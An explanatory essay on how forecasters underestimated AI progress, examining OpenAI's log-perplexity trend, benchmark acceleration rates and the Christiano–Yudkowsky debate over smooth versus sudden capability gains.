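Most forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, about a third of what models had reached by September.

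Forecasters can make this mistake by extending an old trend after the rate has changed. A forecaster in September 2024 who expected the ECI to keep rising by 6 points a year would have predicted a best score of 147 for June 2026. The actual score was 15 points higher, an increase that would take about ten times as much training compute.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

The most striking acceleration is in pretraining. To measure how badly OpenAI's models predict its code, Pachocki uses log-perplexity:

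log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and newer models are below 0.8. A score of 0.91 means the model gives the right token a geometric average probability of about 40%, and a score of 0.76 means about 47%.

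Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the scores, one for the years before February 2026 and one for the months after it. The error fell by 0.022 a year on the first line and by 0.156 a year on the second, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio between 4 and 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

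The ratio is so high partly because OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved for years. GPT-5.2 predicted the code little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Yet the error had fallen by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other. Progress since February 2026 has been at most about twice as fast as in that earlier period.

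The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was just catching up. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements and it kept adding compute. It then solved the problem and used all the improvements and compute at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the error could have fallen suddenly without AI systems helping with the research, and it should soon start falling more slowly again.

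The measurements could also be flawed. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the scores before and after the change aren't comparable. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in 2024. It wouldn't explain the rapid fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

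Anthropic's error also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in earlier years. The two companies used different text, so their scores can't be compared directly. Still, if a common cause such as AI-assisted research explained most of OpenAI's acceleration, Anthropic should show a similar one.

| Measure | Earlier rate | Later rate | When it changed |
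|---|---|---|---|
| Top chess rating, Swedish list | 54 points a year on average | no lasting increase | – |
| Best ECI score | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | September 2024 |
| Doubling time of METR's time horizon | about 210 days | about 129 days | around 2024 |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | down 0.022 a year | down 0.156 a year | February 2026 |

### Why a faster trend doesn't identify its driver

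The accelerations in the table happened at different times. The ECI sped up in 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining was hardly improving, and neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index sped up when pretraining did. This makes sense if the measures respond to different drivers. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan explains, so a company can greatly improve its models through later training without changing the loss. Three METR researchers suggested in December 2026 that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as long chains of reasoning. If newer models gained more from pretraining but less from reasoning than earlier ones did, the overall rate of progress could stay the same.

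A single measure can't separate drivers that change together. Between September 2024 and the following spring, developers gave models more compute to answer questions, used more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. Epoch AI notes that these changes came within a few months of one another. Models without reasoning also improved faster in that period. Their best score rose by about 3 points a year up to June 2024 and by about 11 a year over the next eight months. The individual scores have errors of several points, so these rates are rough, but they suggest that reasoning wasn't the only cause of the faster progress.

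Chess researchers faced the same difficulty with the 2008 jump on the Swedish list, which reflected both faster computers and a new engine. But they could compare it with the jump on lists that had kept their old hardware. The Swedish jump was about 120 points larger, so the faster computers probably accounted for roughly that much. AI researchers can sometimes run a similar test, as Patel and Han did for data and training recipes, but only on small models. Nobody outside the leading companies can retrain a 2026 model with the data or algorithms of 2024.

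Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic gives some evidence about what speeds up AI progress. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Both companies may have sped up when they began using reinforcement learning on a large scale, which Anthropic did later. This is a simpler explanation than the popular view that Anthropic sped up because coding agents helped with its research, since OpenAI's acceleration was about the same size and came before agents were good enough to help much.

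It can also be hard to tell a one-time jump in progress from a lasting increase in speed. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models and found that the data fit a one-time jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued that a jump alone couldn't explain the data. A single jump could come from training a much larger model, whereas a lasting increase in speed needs a driver that keeps contributing, such as AI help with research. With so few models, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the jump and how much from faster progress afterward.

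### Smooth progress or sudden jumps?

Christiano and Yudkowsky have argued for years about whether AI will advance continuously or in sharp jumps. Christiano wrote in 2018 that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous effect on the world, somebody will probably have built a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect. His reason was that many people are trying to build useful AI, and a worse version is usually possible sooner. He expected the world economy to double within a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year, so people would see progress speeding up even if it became extremely fast.

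Yudkowsky thought the decisive step could come with much less warning. One of his main examples is human evolution. Human brains have much in common with chimpanzee brains, yet only humans built a technological civilization. A modest improvement in an AI's design might likewise give it abilities that earlier versions almost completely lacked. He also doubted that the economy would change much before this happened.

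Christiano's view fits the overall measures better so far. The ECI has risen along a fairly straight line since September 2024, and its largest recent jump equaled no more than about two years of earlier progress. ryan_greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might produce a sudden leap by August 2025 in the length of tasks AI could do, but by then progress was only about 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps. The leading companies have also stayed within months of one another, whereas Yudkowsky had expected a small team to get far ahead.

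In early 2022, Christiano and Yudkowsky recorded how likely they thought it was that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said about 8%, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. AI did reach it by then, which counts slightly in Yudkowsky's favor, though both thought it unlikely.

Steady progress on an index can also produce abilities that seem to arrive suddenly. OpenAI reported that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose log-perplexity was about 0.76, and it expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. Yudkowsky replied that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Christiano's view doesn't require anyone to have made such predictions, but without them a forecaster could have extended the trend in log-perplexity correctly and still been surprised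 by the mathematical results.

The economic part of the dispute is unresolved. Christiano expected economic effects to build up before AI transformed the economy. Todd had found no large effects by October 2026, but they may still come. The most important disagreement is about what happens once AI can do nearly all of the research that improves it. AI had not reached that point in any of these records.
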